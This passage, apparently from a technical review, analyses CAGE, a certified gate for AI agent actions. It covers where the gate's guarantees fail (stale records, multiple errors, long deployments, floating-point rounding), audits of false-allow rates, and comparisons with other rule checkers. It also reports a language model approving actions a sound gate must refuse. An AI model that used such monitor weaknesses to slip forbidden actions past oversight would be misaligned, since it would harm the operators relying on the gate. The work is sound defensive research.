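A change of policy can also make a learned gate outdated. When the researchers changed the thresholds after training, an uncertified gate's false-allow rate under attack rose from 1.7% to 47.5%. The certified gate still had no false allows, presumably because its required margin was large enough to cover the change. But the proof doesn't guarantee this, and a larger change could exceed the margin.

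### Records outside the neighbourhood

All three versions assume the true record lies within the neighbourhood. To choose the neighbourhood's size, Delattre and colleagues introduced faults into the software that assembles records. Faults such as a wrong source label changed one category. After the usual validity checks, 95% of the numerical errors were below about 0.095, so an epsilon of 0.10 covers most of them but not all.

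Old records are a bigger problem. For repeated payments with the same card, the score drifted by more than 0.10 in at least 5% of cases once a record was about ten seconds old. The whole system's false-allow rate was 1.8% with records up to a minute old and 7.1% with records up to 120 days old. All of these errors came from records outside the neighbourhood, so the certificates were not false. Delattre and colleagues recommend recalculating scores at the time of the decision.

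Two category errors at once also break the assumption. In that case, 12.6% to 29.7% of approvals were false allows. The operator can certify for two errors instead, but the gate then checks more combinations and approves fewer actions.

### Failure probability over a long deployment

CAGE-RS allows each certificate a failure probability of 0.1%. If every certificate failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, after 1,000 decisions, and nearly 100% after 10,000. A failed certificate doesn't necessarily mean that a forbidden action was approved, but the guarantee no longer rules that out.

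The operator can limit the probability that any certificate fails during the whole deployment, and divide that limit among the decisions. With a 1% limit over a million decisions, each certificate may fail with a probability of only one in 100 million. The gate then needs much stronger evidence from the same number of noisy copies. In the finance test, the share of safe actions that CAGE-RS approved fell from 12% to 3.5% when the limit covered 1,000 decisions, and to 0.5% when it covered a million.

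Taking up to 8,000 noisy copies, 4 to 16 times as much sampling, raised the share approved to between 22% and 29%. CAGE-Lip approved 64% regardless of how long the deployment lasted, because its certificate involves no sampling. Delattre and colleagues therefore recommend the deterministic versions for long deployments.

They also propose a running audit that counts false allows from any cause, including poor gate fidelity. The operator checks approved actions once their true outcomes are known and uses the exact binomial method to calculate an upper bound on the false-allow rate. The audit divides its 5% failure probability among all the looks at the results, so with 95% confidence the bound holds at every look.

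After 500 to 1,000 checks on card payments, the audit limited the false-allow rate to 2.1%. This limit applies to the share of approvals that are wrong, not to the chance of any wrong approval, so a million approvals could still include 21,000 false allows. The 2.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the starting rate of 28% to 34% that Delattre and colleagues give for another monitoring test on the same data, though the two tests may count false allows differently.

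The audit responds slowly to change because it averages over the whole deployment. When the false-allow rate jumped from 2% to 12% in a simulation, the audit stopped the gate only after 9,881 further checks. A second monitor compares recent results with earlier ones. It detected a large change every time in 15 of 18 configurations, but detected a subtler one at most two thirds of the time.

### Floating-point execution

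CAGE's proofs don't account for floating-point execution. The margin check in CAGE-Lip treats the network as an exact function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but Murray showed that a network running in floating point has no useful Lipschitz constant. The check would need a separate allowance for rounding error to be sound for the running gate, and CAGE-Lip doesn't have one.

The constant also depends on layers with orthogonal weights, which a computer can usually store only approximately. Delattre and colleagues take these layers from *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025). The paper proves that the layers are orthogonal in exact arithmetic and tests their Lipschitz constant empirically, but the tests don't bound the rounding errors.

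CAGE-RS draws Gaussian noise in the ordinary way, without the repair by Voráček and Hein. CAGE-Exact is the least exposed to rounding error because it does only a few operations per limit, so rounding should matter only when a record is almost exactly at the edge of what the gate may approve. About one in 100,000 evaluations on card payments was that close. CAGE-Exact gave the same answer as Open Policy Agent in all 200,000 comparisons, although such tests cannot prove that the two always agree.

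Nobody has reported a false certificate from CAGE caused by rounding. With epsilon at 0.10 and few fields, such errors are probably far rarer than those from poor gate fidelity or old records.

### Rule checkers without such certificates

Most run-time rule checkers for agents apply the policy only to the action and record they observe. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that name an event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user before a transfer to anyone outside the family. Its checker stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs and took only milliseconds. Rules written by a language model for a household robot caught only about 71% of the hazards.

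Some of these checkers do have proofs, but of a different property. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write policy code and a formal verifier prove that the code meets its specification. In the experiments, a language model also extracted the values to be checked from the agent's data, so correct code can receive wrong inputs. The user still has to confirm that the specification expresses what they intended.

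*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor enforces its rules whatever the language model proposes. The proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the monitor reads each one correctly. CAGE relaxes the second assumption by allowing small errors in the record.

Delattre and colleagues conclude from the published designs of AgentSpec and VeriGuard that both would approve the payment in the example. A rule checker could still give the right answer if someone wrote a stricter rule. The strictest threshold minus the permitted drift is 0.52 − 0.10 = 0.42, so a rule that approves only scores up to 0.42 matches the joint check. CAGE-Exact derives such limits automatically, which is more useful when a policy has many fields and categories.

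A language model is not a reliable substitute for this calculation. Delattre and colleagues gave a model the exact neighbourhood and asked it to consider the worst case. It approved an average of 44% of the actions that any sound gate must refuse, and the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across three wordings of the same instruction.

Rule checkers can also enforce limits that span several actions, which CAGE can't do because it certifies each decision separately. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) track how often an agent has used each permission. If an agent may email a report once, their checker blocks a second attempt even if the first failed. They used the proof checker Lean to prove properties of the core that runs, but they still have to trust the Python code that translates the policy for that core.

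An approval can also expire between the check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software deployment but loses its only approval before the deployment starts. Its solution is to check the approval, and the facts it depends on, at the moment the action takes effect.
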